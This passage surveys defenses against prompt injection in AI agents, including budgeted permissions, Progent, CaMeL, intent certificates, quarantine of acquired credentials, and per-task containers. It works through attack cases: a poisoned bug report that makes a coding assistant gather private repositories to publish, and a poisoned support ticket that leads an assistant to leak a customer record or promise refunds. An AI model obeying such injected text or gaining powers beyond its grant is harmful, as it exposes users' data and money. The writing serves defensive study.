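Every extra permission expires after a set time and draws on a budget that refills slowly. Together, the permissions use up the budget at a rate of *s* × Σ*hw* per minute. The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, and *h* starts at 1 and grows with repeated requests. The multiplier *s* is 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of a forbidden combination of three properties that the session already has. So *s* is 1.5 when the session has one property and 3 when it has two, and the system always refuses the third. The agent's model receives these rates and can choose a tool that uses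 less of the budget or give a permission back early.

In Parkinson and colleagues' worked example, a programming assistant reads public bug reports, one of which contains an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The assistant requests access to one private repository per minute. The first uses 3.5 units of its budget a minute, and the eighth brings the total to 49.3. The budget doesn't cover a ninth, so the owner gets a single request for 22 repositories, which looks odd for an assistant summarising bug reports. When the budget runs out, all eight permissions end. The ceiling blocks both attempts to publish, including one made after the assistant has lost access to the private code.

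The assistant had access to each of the eight repositories for at least 11 minutes, long enough to copy the code. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that only the ceiling prevented the leak.

The example comes from a short simulation with illustrative numbers. The proposal includes no test set, attack rate or count of completed tasks. Its main hypothesis, that models choose weaker tools when they see the cost, is also untested. Agents do have room to improve. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

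### A poisoned ticket under each design

Suppose ticket 812 contains a hidden instruction. The table applies each design's rules to three such instructions and to a ticket without one. Nobody has run this test, so the table shows what should follow from the rules.

| What the ticket leads the assistant to do | Progent | CaMeL | Intent certificates | Elastic least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
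| Email customer 4471's record to a stranger | Refused, unless someone approves a wider policy | Refused, because the plan has no such step | Refused, if the certificate names the customer or the recipient | Refused by the ceiling |
| Email that record to the ticket's author | Refused only if the policy limits lookups | Refused | Refused, if the certificate names the customer | Refused by the ceiling |
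| Promise the author a refund | Permitted | Permitted | Held for review | Permitted, if the assistant has read no customer record |
| Send an honest reply that uses the author's record | Permitted, perhaps after an approval | Permitted, with an exception for text based on the ticket | Held for review | Refused, unless the owner makes an exception |

In the second row, Progent would let the email through if the company permitted all reading, as the researchers did on AgentDojo. The lookup would be allowed, the recipient would be correct, and no rule would check whose record is in the text. CaMeL's plan takes the customer's number from the ticket system instead of the ticket's text. Even if a badly written plan took it from the text, the label on record 4471 would still stop the email.

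The last row is a problem for elastic least privilege, which forbids combining the three things the assistant does to answer a ticket: reading a stranger's text, looking up private data and sending a message. Parkinson and colleagues concede that the ceiling blocks some legitimate work, and propose either a one-time exception from the owner or a trusted step that cleans the data before a new session uses it. The company might instead build a reply tool that can write only to the ticket's author and label it as harmless, but a wrong label would then defeat the ceiling.

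All four designs also depend on a trustworthy request. "Answer ticket 812" can be trusted when an employee types it. If the assistant starts automatically when a ticket arrives, the company must supply a fixed instruction, and the customer's words must never count as the request. Keeping the two separate is harder when customers chat with the assistant directly. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats the user's request as untrusted too, and compares it with the organisation's rules, the agent's role and its developer's intended purpose.

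### Permissions that an agent gains while working

A permitted call can return a new permission. The courier's claims service might respond to a claim with a claim number and a token for tracking it. If the token also lets its holder redirect parcels, the assistant now has a power nobody at the company considered, even though the call that returned the token passed every check.

In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang call this the post-fulfillment activation gap. In their example, an agent is allowed to spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The price, order and receipt are correct, but the machine arrives with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. Spending limits don't close the gap, because an agent limited to one helper could still get four by opening four free accounts. A refund doesn't destroy the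 credential either.

Zhu and Wang put whatever a call returns into quarantine, where the agent can't use it. A separate component queries the provider to find out what the new resource can do. The system then decides whether to activate it, taking into account everything the agent already holds. A rule can therefore let an agent read sensitive data or publish, but not both. Instead of the raw credential, the agent gets a reference that works only through a broker, which checks each later use.

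Zhu and Wang's reference version accepted all 20 legitimate sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a separate test with Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, both legitimate cases completed and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a container without authorization. Zhu and Wang defined these cases in advance, so the tests show that the software follows its rules, but not how well it would resist an attacker looking for other cases. The design also assumes that every route passes through the broker and that providers supply reliable information. The courier would have to state what its token permits in a form that software can verify.

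### Agyn: a separate container and identity for each task

These checks fail if the agent can go around them, for example by finding the database password on its own machine. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform built to prevent this. The platform starts a separate instance of an agent for each user and conversation. The agent and each MCP server run in separate containers, each with its own files and processes. The platform gives a password only to the container that needs it, usually the MCP server's. A hijacked support assistant could still ask the MCP server for database records, but it couldn't read the server's password and use it elsewhere.

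Each instance also gets its own cryptographic identity at startup, and Agyn deletes that identity when the instance stops, by default after five idle minutes. Services can therefore identify the calling agent, and rules block every connection the company hasn't explicitly allowed. However, the conversation and files carry over to the next instance. If they include a poisoned ticket, the new instance presumably reads it again under its new identity.

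Benkovich and Valkov work for the company that makes Agyn, and they report no tests of how it withstands attacks. The separation is incomplete because the containers of one instance share an internal network interface. A hijacked agent could presumably still send requests to all the MCP servers running beside it.

### Who writes the rules

People have to write the policies, and they do it badly when there are many to write. Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also describes Progent's hand-written policies as error-prone.

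Models have had mixed results writing policies. When Zhu and Wang had three models each produce certificates for 55 requests, the models identified the type of action correctly in 73% to 85% of cases but the exact limits on records in only 18% to 58%. GPT-OSS-120B, the best at limits, marked 86% of the high-risk requests for immediate execution. Progent's model-written policies did far better at stopping attacks. One likely reason is that many of those attacks needed a tool or recipient that the user's task didn't, so even a rough policy blocked them. Stopping an inflated refund requires an exact limit, because the refund uses the right tool and goes to the right customer.

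A model that writes policies may also read the attacker's text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that a hostile tool result could lead Progent to loosen its own rules. The solver in step 4 prevents this only if someone reviews the expansions it finds instead of letting them be approved automatically.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) keeps models out of this step. Whoever starts a session declares its purpose and the permitted resources and actions, and the declaration can only restrict existing permissions. The company can have the system either refuse actions outside the declaration or allow them and log them. Employees won't write a declaration for every ticket, but the support assistant does the same job all day, so the company could write one template and have the ticket system fill in the ticket and customer numbers. For this assistant, that seems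 safer than having a model write a new policy each time. A general-purpose assistant gets too many kinds of request for templates to cover.

### Lost work and approval fatigue

The stricter designs all pass difficult cases to a person, who may stop reading requests before approving them. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but someone who has just approved a long run of sensible requests is poorly prepared to notice that the next one is an attack.

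The number of prompts depends heavily on the design. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. If the support assistant handled 500 tickets a day with two updates each, employees would have to approve 60 updates a day at that rate. Tallam and Miller would instead sort actions by risk, allowing harmless reads without approval and asking for a quick confirmation of small changes. They put every outgoing email in the highest tier, which requires multi-factor approval. Almost every ticket ends with an email, so employees would face about 500 approvals a day, and the assistant would save them little work.

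Elastic least privilege would combine related requests into one, as with the 22 repositories. Parkinson and colleagues add that the explanation shown to an owner should come from facts the system holds, such as the task and the permissions requested. An agent under an attacker's control could write a convincing explanation of its own.

### Harm through permitted actions

Shi and colleagues say Progent's scope excludes attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as one that makes a shopping agent prefer the attacker's product among several valid choices. Progent also doesn't examine what an agent tells its user, so an assistant that summarises a poisoned ticket might repeat the attacker's instruction to the employee, who could then carry it out herself.

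*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses refunds as its example. An agent may have permission to pay refunds up to a limit. Ordinary authorization doesn't determine whether a particular refund below that limit needs a manager's decision or the customer's consent, or whether it falls in a period when the company pays no refunds.

The company can write some of these conditions as rules, such as sending any refund on an order less than a week old to a manager. It can also cap what the assistant pays out in a day, which limits the loss from attacks the rules don't cover. A promise in an email is harder to control, because the assistant needs permission to write to customers and the promise is only text. The company could have software insert the refund terms from a fixed template and let the model write the rest, but someone would still have to check that the rest contains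 no other promises.
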